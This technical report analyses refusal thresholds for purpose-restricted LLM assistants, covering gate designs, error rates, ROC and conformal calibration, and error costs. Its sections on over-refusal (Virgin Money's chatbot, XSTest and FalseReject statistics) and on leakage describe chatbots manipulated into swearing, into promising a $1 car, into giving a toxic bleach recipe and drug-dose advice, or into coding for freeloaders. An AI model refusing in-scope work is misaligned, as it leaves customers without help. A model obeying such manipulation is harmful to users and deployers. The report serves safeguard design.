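# Setting refusal thresholds for language model assistants limited to one purpose

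## Assistants limited to one purpose and the decision to refuse

A purpose-restricted assistant is a language model that an organisation deploys for one stated job, such as answering a bank's customers, and that should decline requests for anything else. The underlying model can do much more than that job. A model that can explain how to freeze a lost card can also write a poem or debug a Python script, and will do so for anyone who asks unless something prevents it. The deployer is the organisation that sets the purpose and answers for the assistant's conduct. Requests within the purpose are in scope and all others are out of scope. The next section discusses the harder question of where to draw that line. Such restrictions are common. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) found 17 chatbot plugins on 17,474 websites by April 2025, and 97% of the 219 sets of chatbot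 instructions they recovered told the chatbot to turn away questions outside its scope.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for single-purpose assistants, gives the full instructions for a bank's assistant called BankHelper. BankHelper explains how to check a balance, activate a card or reset a password. It may not move money, give financial advice or discuss politics, and it must answer any request outside its scope with a fixed one-sentence apology. An assistant roughly like this is the running example from here on.

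### Why deployers restrict their assistants

The plainest reason is money. The deployer pays for the computing behind every answer, and help with a stranger's homework earns a bank nothing.

Liability matters more in regulated trades. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, point out that a harmless off-topic question can still lead an assistant to give medical or legal advice by accident. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant that only answers questions about configuring a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, the reply may breach regulatory limits even if it is medically correct, so checking answers for accuracy does not solve the problem.

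Off-topic answers can also affect a company's reputation. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported that the restaurant chain's agent answered coding questions, a fault Chipotle has since fixed. The article rates the affair a minor embarrassment that drew more jokes than anger. It reserves the word "crisis" for failures involving pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice, which make up much of what people write to their bank about. Suppliers are under pressure too. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, cite an apology to the retailer Gap from Sierra, a startup valued at $10 billion, as an example of technology companies struggling to keep chatbots on topic.

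A narrow assistant is also easier to test. NIST's *Map*, part of the playbook that accompanies the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework (both are under revision), advises that a narrow scope makes risks easier to identify, measure and manage. It contrasts open-ended chatbots on the public internet with a task-specific one that gives templated replies along a defined path. For example, a bank's testers can list most of what customers ask about card activation, which would be impossible for everything a general chatbot might face. This advantage depends on the restriction holding, since an assistant that answers anything under the bank's name has all the risks of a general chatbot.

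### Where the decision can sit

A deployer can put the decision to refuse in several places, and many use more than one. The easiest to set up is the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. BankHelper's rules are a system prompt. Any refusal is then generated as part of the model's reply, and the deployer can adjust little except the prompt's wording.

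Alternatively, a separate classifier can check each message before the main model processes it. Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency built one that takes both the system prompt and the user's message as input, so it can serve many assistants. It scores how likely the message is to be off topic, from 0 to 1. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, places topic control at this stage. It also describes checks on retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, calls to outside tools and the finished output. An output check can catch an off-topic answer to a message that looked innocent, but only after the deployer has paid to generate that answer.

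*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to make a model accept one set of requests and reject another. The most direct is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples where every request from the reject set gets the same short refusal. Circuit Breakers instead trains the model to keep its internal representations steady for accepted tasks and to push them at right angles to their original direction for rejected ones, which leaves the model unable to generate an answer. The paper also tests a probe, a small classifier that leaves the model unchanged and uses its internal activations to predict whether a request should be accepted or rejected.

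Yunis and colleagues called system prompts and relevance classifiers brittle, which is one argument for layering defenses. *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism* (2025) describes an assistant for visitors to Hsinchu, Taiwan, that pairs a scope rule in the system prompt with a gatekeeper in front of the model. The gatekeeper sorts messages by intent, searches them for signs of tampering, and compares each one with the assistant's stored tourism texts. If the highest similarity score is below 0.70, the message does not reach the model.

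The gate is the component that decides whether the assistant answers or refuses a request, wherever that component sits. An abstention is a decision, for any reason, to withhold an answer. A refusal is an abstention that the assistant states to the user.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most gates give each request a refusal score, a number that is higher when refusal looks more appropriate, and refuse when the score is above a threshold. In practice, the scores that gates compute come in different units, and some are higher when refusal looks less appropriate. The Hsinchu gatekeeper measures similarity, which is high for requests that belong, so its refusal score is the similarity with the sign reversed. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, documentation for a ready-made scope check, also has a threshold of 0.7 in its sample configuration and gives no reason for the number. Its agreement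 with the Hsinchu threshold is a coincidence. In OpenAI's sample output, a message passes unflagged with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold, so that confidence can hardly be a refusal score. Perhaps it measures confidence in whichever verdict the model reached.

Some gates return a label without a score. NVIDIA's *Topic Control* describes a model that returns only "on-topic" or "off-topic", so the deployer can edit the rules but has no threshold to adjust. A deployer with access to the model's probabilities can often recover a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail for Taiwanese usage, builds its score from the probability that the language model assigns to the first token (word or word fragment) of its verdict.

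A gate can make two kinds of error. Refusing a request that is in scope is over-refusal, and answering one that is out of scope is leakage. Each has a rate with its own denominator:

- False-refusal rate = in-scope requests refused ÷ all in-scope requests
- Leakage rate = out-of-scope requests answered ÷ all out-of-scope requests

The out-of-scope share, π, is the fraction of all requests that are out of scope, and the answer rate is the fraction of all requests that the gate answers.

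Lei and colleagues report the complements of the two error rates, which are the rates of accepting in-domain questions and refusing out-of-domain ones, and combine them into a single score using the harmonic mean. This score treats the two rates alike regardless of how serious each error is or how common each kind of request is, so a deployer also needs the separate rates.

The bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, 9,000 in scope and 1,000 out of scope, so π is 0.1. A wrong refusal costs the bank 1 unit and a leak costs 4. Suppose the threshold stands where the gate refuses 5% of in-scope messages and answers 6% of out-of-scope ones. A day then looks like this:

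| | Answered | Refused | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In scope | 8,550 | 450 (over-refusal) | 9,000 |
| Out of scope | 60 (leakage) | 940 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,610 | 1,390 | 10,000 |

The answer rate is 86.1%. The gate wrongly refuses only one in twenty proper banking questions, but those errors account for 450 of the 1,390 refusals, almost a third, because in-scope messages outnumber the others nine to one.

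The bank can run the same gate with a lower threshold, which refuses more, or a higher one, which refuses less:

| Setting | False-refusal rate | Leakage rate | Wrong refusals a day | Leaks a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 10% | 2% | 900 | 20 |
| Middle | 5% | 6% | 450 | 60 |
| Loose | 1% | 20% | 90 | 200 |

Moving from the loose to the middle setting prevents 140 leaks a day but adds 360 wrong refusals. Moving from middle to strict prevents only 40 more leaks and adds another 450 wrong refusals. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how bad a leak is compared with a wrong refusal, and the calculation is in the section on the reject option. If the bank instead replaced its classifier with one that better separated the two kinds of message, it might reduce both errors below their levels at the middle setting, to 3% false refusals (270 a day) and 4% leakage (40 a day).

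Real systems have similar adjustable thresholds. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a model that decides whether an AI agent should act, ask a human or refuse. Its three settings, autonomous, balanced and conservative, differ only in the threshold between acting and asking. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), making a classifier stricter by lowering its threshold from 0.37 to 0.15 raised recall, the share of bad requests that it flags, from 85% to 100%. But precision, the share of flagged requests that were bad, fell from 77% to 55%. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the share of acceptable requests it flagged rose from a quarter to 83%.

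### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a gate performs at every possible threshold. The horizontal axis is the false-refusal rate, and the vertical axis is the share of out-of-scope requests that the gate refuses, which is one minus the leakage rate. A gate that answers everything sits in the bottom left corner and a gate that refuses everything in the top right, and lowering the threshold moves the gate along the curve towards the top right. The bank's loose setting has a false-refusal rate of 1% and refuses 80% of out-of-scope requests, the middle setting 5% and 94%, and the strict setting 10% and 98%, so the curve climbs almost vertically at first and then flattens. A score that carried no information would give a straight diagonal. The better the score, the closer the curve bends to the top left corner, where both error rates are zero.

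The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-scope request scores higher than a randomly chosen in-scope one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Vendors and researchers often quote AUC, but it does not give the error rates at any particular threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports that public code for a set of text-similarity guardrails estimated error rates at a fixed threshold by interpolating between points on the ROC curve, when it should have counted decisions. For one simple classifier, the reported false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%, but a direct count gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. Counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of 21 configurations but did not affect the ranking, and one of the classifiers had an AUC of 0.998 both before and after the correction.

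### Two meanings of coverage and of calibration

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) define coverage as the answer rate, the share of cases that a classifier does not reject. They plot it against selective risk, the average loss on answered cases, as the threshold moves. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) use the word differently in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out examples to attach a guarantee to a model's output, typically a set of candidate answers, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The same system could therefore have 86% coverage in the first sense and 95% in the second.

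Both senses of "coverage" are in current use, sometimes in papers with confusingly similar titles. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses the term for the share of a guardrail's decisions that the system accepts without challenge. That share is about 36% for one guardrail when the tolerated error is 10%. *ConformalGuard* (2026), from the same month, uses it for the conformal guarantee. The following sections use "answer rate" for the first sense and "conformal coverage" for the second.

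The word "calibration" also has two meanings. A probability score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that 70% of requests scored 0.7 are out of scope. Chua and colleagues check their classifier for this. In conformal work, calibration is the step in which the deployer sets aside labelled requests, called the calibration set, and uses their scores to fix a threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give 500 examples as a moderate number. The score need not be a probability, and the guarantee holds even if the score is bad, although the gate is then useless.

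Squaring every score leaves the order of the messages unchanged, so the ROC curve also stays the same. A threshold of 0.49 now refuses exactly the messages that 0.7 refused before, and the conformal step could still select this threshold just as easily. But 70% of the messages that now score 0.49 are out of scope, so the score is no longer a calibrated probability.

### Grounds for a threshold

Without a stated aim, no one can judge whether a threshold is right. The deployer can state costs, as the bank does with its 1 and 4, or a limit, such as refusing no more than 5% of in-scope messages. Geifman and El-Yaniv observe that meaningful costs are hard to work out in many applications, which favours limits. NIST advises organisations to record both, by regularly evaluating the costs of system failures and setting the greatest risk they will tolerate.

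The deployer must also know the error rate at the threshold it has chosen. Deployers usually tune the threshold on a validation set, but *ConformalGuard* objects that this gives a point estimate with no finite-sample guarantee. If the bank tests its gate on 200 in-scope messages and finds ten wrong refusals, it will estimate an error rate of 5%, but another 200 messages from the same customers could easily have produced six or fifteen. Small differences in the error rate matter when there are many messages. In the email filter that *ConformalGuard* uses as its example, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5% increases the number of legitimate messages sent to human reviewers from 500 to 750 a day.

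Finally, an error rate holds only under certain conditions, which the deployer should be able to name. Basic conformal methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the calibration and future requests does not depend on their order. This assumption can fail when a new mortgage product changes what customers ask about, or when a user rewords a request until the gate lets it through.

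## What counts as out of scope

A request is out of scope if the deployer's rule does not allow the assistant to answer it. If a bank adds mortgages to its assistant's job, mortgage questions come into scope, even though the model and the customers have not changed. Past messages can show what customers ask for, but only the bank can decide which requests its assistant should answer.

Researchers and vendors often replace this definition with something easier to measure. Some test whether a request is unlike the gate's training data, some whether the assistant has the information to answer it, and some whether an answer would do harm. Each of these properties can come apart from scope in both directions:

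| Property | In scope, but has the property | Out of scope, but lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike the training data | A question about a card that the bank launched this morning | A request for a birthday poem, a kind of message common in training data |
| Unanswerable | "Why did my payment fail?", when the assistant cannot see payment records | "What is the capital of Peru?" |
| Harmful | Help with resetting the password on a former partner's account | A request for a soup recipe |

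These requests need different handling. A gate that flags unfamiliar messages might refuse questions about the new card on launch day, when customers have the most to ask, and let the poem through. The customer whose payment failed needs someone who can see the records, and an apology for being unable to discuss other subjects would confuse him. BankHelper covers password resets, so a scope check may pass the request about the former partner's account, and the bank needs a separate safety rule to stop it. A later section shows how to combine doubt about scope with doubt about the answer.

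### Hard cases for the bank's assistant

BankHelper's instructions list jobs and prohibitions, and much of what customers write fits neither list neatly.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant whether a rival bank's mortgage offer beats the bank's own rates. If the assistant's purpose includes mortgages, it can give the bank's published rates, but telling the customer which mortgage to take is financial advice, which the instructions forbid. The October 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, gives a similar example (OpenAI, 2025). A shop's assistant has instructions to steer customers towards the shop's own goods. When a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, the assistant declines and offers to describe similar products that the shop sells. The bank's assistant could likewise decline the comparison and give the bank's own rates.

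Another customer pastes in a letter from the bank about missed repayments and asks the assistant to translate it into Polish. A rule that lists allowed subjects would permit this, since the letter concerns the customer's account, while a rule that lists allowed tasks would permit it only if translation is one of them. The bank may well want its customers to understand its letters, but it is responsible if the assistant gets a repayment deadline wrong. It could reasonably allow or refuse the request, but it has to decide which, because a classifier can't infer a policy the bank never set.

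"What does a replacement card cost, and can you write a script to add up my spending?" is one message with two requests. A gate that gives the whole message a single verdict must make an error: if it answers, the script leaks, and if it refuses, the customer does not learn the fee. Scope therefore belongs to requests, and the gate should separate them before it scores them. (The bank's 10,000 messages a day contain one request each, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

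A harder case is a customer who writes that a fraudster has emptied her account and that she cannot see a way to go on. Reporting the fraud is ordinary banking business. The rest of her message is out of scope, but BankHelper's fixed apology would be a terrible reply to it. The bank should write an exception into its rule so that the assistant gives crisis contacts and brings in a person. The model's supplier may also have a policy on this. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, a deployer cannot stop the model from pointing users to emergency services when life is at risk. OpenAI promised easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products, and encouraged but did not require outside developers to offer the same.

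Some follow-up messages can't be classified without the conversation before them. If a customer has just asked about the fee on one card and then writes, "And the other one?", a classifier that receives only the system prompt and the latest message, as Chua and colleagues' does, cannot tell whether the question is in scope. OpenAI advises that when a model cannot tell a follow-up from a change of subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as relevant, while considering cues such as the time between messages. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a subsection on context, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what people intend. The classifier needs the same history as the model, or it will refuse follow-ups that the model would have understood.

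### Requests the deployer did not foresee

When the bank's rule doesn't cover a request, the model behind the assistant relies on its maker's training. OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to the new text, quoted at more length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", but one that privately decides what people really want substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to instructions from developers, its word for deployers.

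The October 2025 version has a more concrete example. The system prompt describes a recipe app's agent that provides "recipes and culinary advice", and the prompt contains no prohibitions. A user asks for the latest sports news. OpenAI wants the model to steer the user back to cooking, because the request violates "the spirit of the developer's instructions". Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the example is probably still a fair guide.

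In Anthropic's best-known example, an operator (Anthropic's word for a deployer) has written a prompt about customer service for a particular software product, and a user asks a general coding question. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude "can typically help", since the operator would probably want it to. Mowshowitz sums up the default as acting broadly unless told not to.

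The two examples conflict less than they seem to. In both, the model can easily guess what the deployer would want, because coding is close to software support and sports news is far from recipes. The bank's Polish letter falls somewhere in between. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so are little help with difficult cases.

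There is a good case for allowing any topic the rule doesn't mention. Nobody can list every proper question in advance, and nine in ten of the bank's messages are in scope, so a gate that refuses whatever the rule omits will turn away many real customers. Those customers go without an answer, whereas the bank can prohibit an unwanted topic as soon as it notices one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the assistant may refuse only when the "chain of command", the company's ranking of whose instructions prevail, requires it, but the recipe example shows that an implied restriction can count as a requirement.

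The case for refusing requests that the system prompt does not mention rests on testing and responsibility. The bank has tested its assistant only on the jobs it listed, but answers on anything else still go out under its name. Customers cannot see the system prompt, so they cannot tell when they are asking about something the bank has not tested. The bank may not notice an unwanted topic until a customer has acted on a bad answer, and operators tend to add prohibitions one at a time, after such incidents.

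For a bank the second case is stronger, because leaks are four times as bad for it as wrong refusals. The bank should state that anything it has not listed is out of scope, as do BankHelper's instructions and nearly all of those that Kaya and colleagues recovered. This rule leaves less to guess, though someone still has to decide how much "help with cards" includes. A recipe app could reasonably choose the opposite default, since it risks little by answering a stray question about sport. In either case the deployer should test what the model does, because both companies warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

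### How benchmarks draw the boundary

Benchmarks need a boundary that labellers can apply to thousands of queries. In 2019 Larson and colleagues released CLINC150, a benchmark with an explicit out-of-scope class. It has 22,500 short queries covering 150 intents, or things a user might want, in ten domains that include banking and travel. Another 1,200 queries match none of the 150 intents and make up the out-of-scope class. Some began as mistakes, when crowd workers asked to write a query for a listed intent wrote something else. Larson and colleagues found that classifiers that did well on the listed intents struggled to recognise out-of-scope queries. The section on conformal limits for wrong refusals covers later results on this benchmark.

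CLINC150 defines scope with a list of 150 intents. The boundary is clear, but it is specific to one imaginary assistant. The list includes translation and telling jokes, so a gate trained on these labels would learn to accept requests that BankHelper must refuse. The benchmark also cannot test follow-ups, because each query stands alone.

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) uses "out of scope" differently. It studies assistants that answer from a retrieved document, and it calls a question out of scope when the question looks relevant to the document but the document does not contain the answer. This report calls such a question unanswerable. If a bank's assistant retrieved a page that omitted the overdraft fee, a customer's question about that fee would be out of scope by *ELOQ*'s definition but still in scope for the bank.

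To generate such questions, Peng and colleagues had a language model extract factual claims from 2,000 news articles. They then hid a third of the claims at a time and had the model guess the missing ones without seeing the article. They kept the guesses that the article did not support and turned them into questions. These questions closely resemble their sources. Five retrieval systems searching the whole collection ranked the source article first for 46% to 56% of the questions and in the top ten for 75% to 85%. A gate like the Hsinchu tourism assistant's, which passes messages similar enough to its stored texts, would probably let most of them through.

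Six models then tried to answer from the articles. With a plain instruction to use the document, GPT-3.5 identified 14% of the out-of-scope questions as unanswerable, and Llama 3.3 70B identified 71%. A prompt to reason step by step raised these figures to 61% and 92%. That prompt, which Peng and colleagues describe as merely an invitation to reason, also included an instruction to state explicitly when the document could not answer the question. This instruction may explain much of the improvement. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better, but a deployer can easily add such an instruction to any prompt.

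### Disagreement among labellers

Two people who apply the same scope rule will sometimes disagree. In *ELOQ*, two trained graduate students labelled each of 216 questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 across three pairs of annotators. Peng and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the pairs disagreed on 21 questions, or about one in ten. These annotators had a fairly narrow question and the document in front of them. Labellers deciding whether translating a letter is "customer service" will probably disagree more often.

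This disagreement among labellers limits what any threshold can achieve. Suppose a share p of competent labellers would call a message out of scope. Answering the message goes against the judgement of a share p of them, and refusing it goes against the remaining 1 − p. The lowest possible rate of disagreement for that message is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and no threshold can bring the overall rate below the average of these minimums across all messages. If labellers split evenly on 400 of the bank's 10,000 daily messages, a gate that is perfect on all the others will still differ from a randomly chosen labeller about 200 times a day.

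Plain labelling mistakes distort the measured leakage rate most. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 2% of the bank's in-scope messages as out of scope and make no other mistakes. That adds 180 proper banking questions to the 1,000 messages that really are out of scope. A perfect gate would answer all 180, so the bank would measure a leakage rate of 180 in 1,180, or 15%. To get the measured rate down to 2%, the bank would have to set a threshold that refuses at least 157 of those proper questions, along with any others that score like them. A 2% mistake in the opposite direction would add only 20 messages to a group of 9,000, which would have little effect.

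Peng and colleagues had two further annotators settle every disagreement. This gives each question the single label a calibration set needs, but it hides how close the decision was, so a deployer should also keep the original votes. If most of the split votes concern translated letters, the bank can add a sentence about translation to its rule and have those messages relabelled, which may help more than a better classifier would.

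### Alternatives to a flat refusal

A clarifying question helps when the assistant is unsure what the customer means. "Can you look at this letter for me?" may come from a customer who suspects that the letter is a fraud, or from one who wants a job application proofread, and one question will settle which. If asking does the bank 0.2 units of harm through annoyance and always settles the matter, it is better than refusing whenever the message is more than 20% likely to be in scope, since a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm. Asking doesn't help when the assistant is unsure what the rule covers, because the customer with the Polish letter has already said what she wants. OpenAI also rightly warns against unnecessary clarifying questions. Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which over half of natural questions were ambiguous, so an assistant that asked every time would be exhausting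 to use.

When a message combines requests that are in and out of scope, the assistant can answer the part that is in scope. For example, if a customer asks a bank's assistant for the price of a replacement card and for a script, the assistant gives the price and says that it cannot write the script. Similarly, if a customer asks about a rival's mortgage, the assistant can give the bank's own rate without making a recommendation.

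Referral is better when the customer has a legitimate need that the assistant cannot meet. The failed payment should go to staff who can see the records, the choice of mortgage to a qualified adviser, and the distressed customer to a person straight away. A referral should also make clear that the assistant will not help. OpenAI's sample reply for the recipe app mentions the assistant's expertise in cooking and offers a recipe, but does not quite make this clear. Anthropic lets Claude withhold its reasons but wants it to be "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping", which is more useful to a customer who needs to know whether to look elsewhere.

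The bank should count a referral to the call centre as a false refusal if the assistant could have answered the question, because the customer has still gone without an answer. Otherwise the bank could bring its false-refusal rate down to zero by referring everyone. The fixed apology will do for the birthday poem, since there is nothing to clarify and nobody at the bank to refer it to.

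## The costs of over-refusal and of leakage

The bank's figures, 1 unit for a wrong refusal and 4 for a leak, are averages over very different events. A customer who gets the fixed apology when she asks about branch hours loses a minute. If she gets it when she asks how to freeze a stolen card, she may lose money, and the bank may have to refund her. The harm from leaks varies even more, because a leak can be anything from a limerick to instructions that could injure someone.

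### Who bears the cost of a wrong refusal

Over-refusal first harms the user who is turned away, especially when the question is within the assistant's purpose. Anyone can get a birthday poem elsewhere for free, but only the bank can answer a question about its own accounts. In January 2025 the fintech commentator David Birch posted a screenshot of a chat in which he had asked Virgin Money, a British bank, whether he could merge two ISAs (tax-free savings accounts). Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reports that the chatbot told Birch not to use words like that, apparently meaning "virgin", and warned that it might end the conversation. The bank said that the error involved more than a single banned word and that this was an older chatbot due for improvement. It also confirmed that Birch could merge his accounts, but by then he had complained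 in public.

The deployer pays when refused customers contact its staff instead. Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) argues that most people will not accept a chatbot's refusal to reverse a fee, although they would eventually accept one from a person. In its data on US banking and telecoms, customers' ratings averaged 40 to 50 for simple digital tasks and fell to near or below zero for complex ones. Bain is a consultancy that sells advice on this subject, and its ratings cover every sort of failure, from login problems to confusing menus. The ratings suggest that refused customers will call the bank, but do not show how many.

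Over-refusal also harms third parties. Refused customers who phone instead lengthen the queue for everyone else, and a landlord may wait for rent because his tenant could not find out why a payment had failed.

### Harmless unrelated answers

Most leaks probably do not harm the person who asked, but they use computing that the deployer pays for and sometimes embarrass the deployer. In March 2026, users found that an Amazon shopping assistant would write code, and CIO.com reproduced the fault in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). The assistant produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

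The similar story about Chipotle, which CX Foundation reported as fact, is in dispute. A Chipotle spokeswoman told CIO.com that the viral post was fake and that the company's chatbot, Pepper, does not use generative AI and cannot code. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that two developers built tools on Pepper to get free coding help, and that Chipotle then changed its product to stop them. The Amazon case is better evidence because these two accounts contradict each other.

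Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO.com that an ordinary support exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request more than 2,000. Suppose the bank had no gate, and each of its 1,000 daily out-of-scope messages used 2,000 tokens while each proper question used 250. The out-of-scope messages would use 47% of all tokens but, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, would cost only $20 a day. The real figure would be higher because the model also has to process the system prompt each time. At the middle setting, with 60 leaks a day, the cost would be $1.20 a day.

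Kale worries that such use could damage an AI budget without anyone noticing. Others quoted in the same article doubt that it matters. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has free accounts, and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner notes that most large companies either have flat-rate plans or run their own models. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), an opinion piece, recommends ignoring the freeloaders because restrictions might also affect legitimate users. It gives the example of a restaurant customer who pastes in the dietary needs of a party of twelve and asks which dishes would suit them. The request is long and expensive but entirely in scope, and a cap on tokens per answer could block it. For a bank of this size, the computing bill alone does not justify turning away many customers.

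The harm from embarrassment is harder to measure. In January 2024 the parcel company DPD disabled part of its chatbot after a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, got it to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, one post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed a system update. Boyle (2024) reports in *DPD customer service chatbot swears and says company is ‘worst delivery firm’* that Beauchamp was trying to find a missing parcel, and that the chatbot could not tell him anything about it or pass him to a person. He asked for the poem after that, so a scope gate would have prevented the publicity but would not have helped him find his parcel.

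### Unqualified advice and unauthorised promises

Advice is more serious because people may act on it. McLaughlin and Holmes tested the website chatbots of two software companies with questions unrelated to either business. The chatbot of Glean, which sells AI search, recommended two or three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20, then answered medical and legal questions about a guest who got hurt there. AutoRabit's chatbot suggested a smaller dose of psilocybin mushrooms for first-time users. McLaughlin and Holmes do not report that anyone was harmed. If someone had been, that person would have suffered most, and the company might have had to explain why its sales chatbot was giving advice on drugs.

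A chatbot's promise can also create liability. In December 2023 a user persuaded the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for $1. The Autopian, which could not verify the screenshots, reported that the dealer dropped the chatbot. According to CX Foundation, the dealer did not honour the offer. The price of a Tahoe is an ordinary topic for a car dealer, so a gate that checked only the topic would have let the request through. The dealer needed a rule about tasks that let the chatbot quote prices but not agree to them.

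### Harmful content

In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched Savey Meal-bot, which made up recipes from the leftovers a customer entered. The political commentator Liam Hehir entered ammonia and bleach, and got a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" with advice to serve it chilled. Other users got recipes for sandwiches with ant poison. The Guardian's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create chlorine gas* (2023) names the wrong gas. As Newshub (2023) reported, ammonia and bleach give off chloramine, which is also toxic.

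The company told the Guardian that a small minority had misused the tool, and it told Newshub that it had rules to keep out items that were not ingredients. Those rules were a scope restriction, and they failed. Again, checking the topic would not have been enough, because each user asked a recipe tool for a recipe. The people who entered bleach seem to have been joking, but someone else could take such a recipe seriously, such as a child or an adult who found it online without knowing it was a joke. The company kept the tool running until March 2025, and PAK’nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), a page that it later updated, gives a total of about 88,300 recipes by then.

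We can't tell from these incidents how often each kind of leak occurs, because newspapers pick the funny and alarming ones. The coverage probably also makes leaks look more common relative to wrong refusals than they are, since Beauchamp's poem was worth sharing, but most customers who get an unhelpful apology just leave. Embarrassing publicity can also lead a company to remove its chatbot and so turn away every user, as the Chevrolet dealer and Virgin Money did. Olson (2025), in *AI’s Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, reports that some companies are giving up chatbots because they fear liability and loss of control.

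### A wrong answer to a proper question

The best-known legal case about a company chatbot involved a wrong answer rather than a leak. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the policy on the airline's bereavement travel page, which the reply linked to, customers could not apply after travelling.

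In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

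A question about bereavement fares is in scope for an airline, so a perfect scope gate would have let it through. Refusing it would have been over-refusal, though a refusal with a link to the right page would have served Moffatt better than the answer did. The airline needed to check whether the answer was correct, which requires a different score. The case therefore gives no reason to make a scope gate stricter, but it does suggest what a court might award if an out-of-scope answer misled a customer in the same way.

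### Why one figure for all leaks misleads

The bank's average of 4 units could come from a mixture like this one, in which all the numbers are illustrative:

| Kind of leak | Number in 100 leaks | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless unrelated answer | 90 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Unqualified advice | 9 | 15 | 135 |
| Harmful content | 1 | 220 | 220 |
| All leaks | 100 | 4 (average) | 400 |

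Suppose the bank retrains its gate so that each day it stops 40 more poems and scripts but lets through five more requests for medical or legal advice. The bank saves 20 units a day on the poems and scripts and loses 75 on the advice, so it is 55 units a day worse off. Counting every leak as 4 units would instead show a saving of 140 units a day, because the total number of leaks falls from 60 a day to 25.

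The average also makes the gate too strict with harmless requests. In this table a leaked poem is rated at 0.5 units, less than the 1 unit for a wrong refusal. If the gate estimates that a message is equally likely to be a banking question or a request for a poem, it should answer. If the alternative to a banking question is a request for a drug dose, it should refuse. A gate can treat these cases differently only if it estimates the kind of request as well as its scope. For a gate that produces a single score, the average of 4 is reasonable only while the mixture of leaks stays the same.

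### Measurements of over-refusal

Most research on over-refusal concerns safety. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Removing the system prompt more than halved the full refusals. Cui and colleagues used language models to generate 80,000 such safe prompts for OR-Bench, released in 2024. Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. Zhang and colleagues still found over-refusal in 2025, when they tested 29 models for FalseReject, a collection of 16,000 prompts in 44 safety categories.

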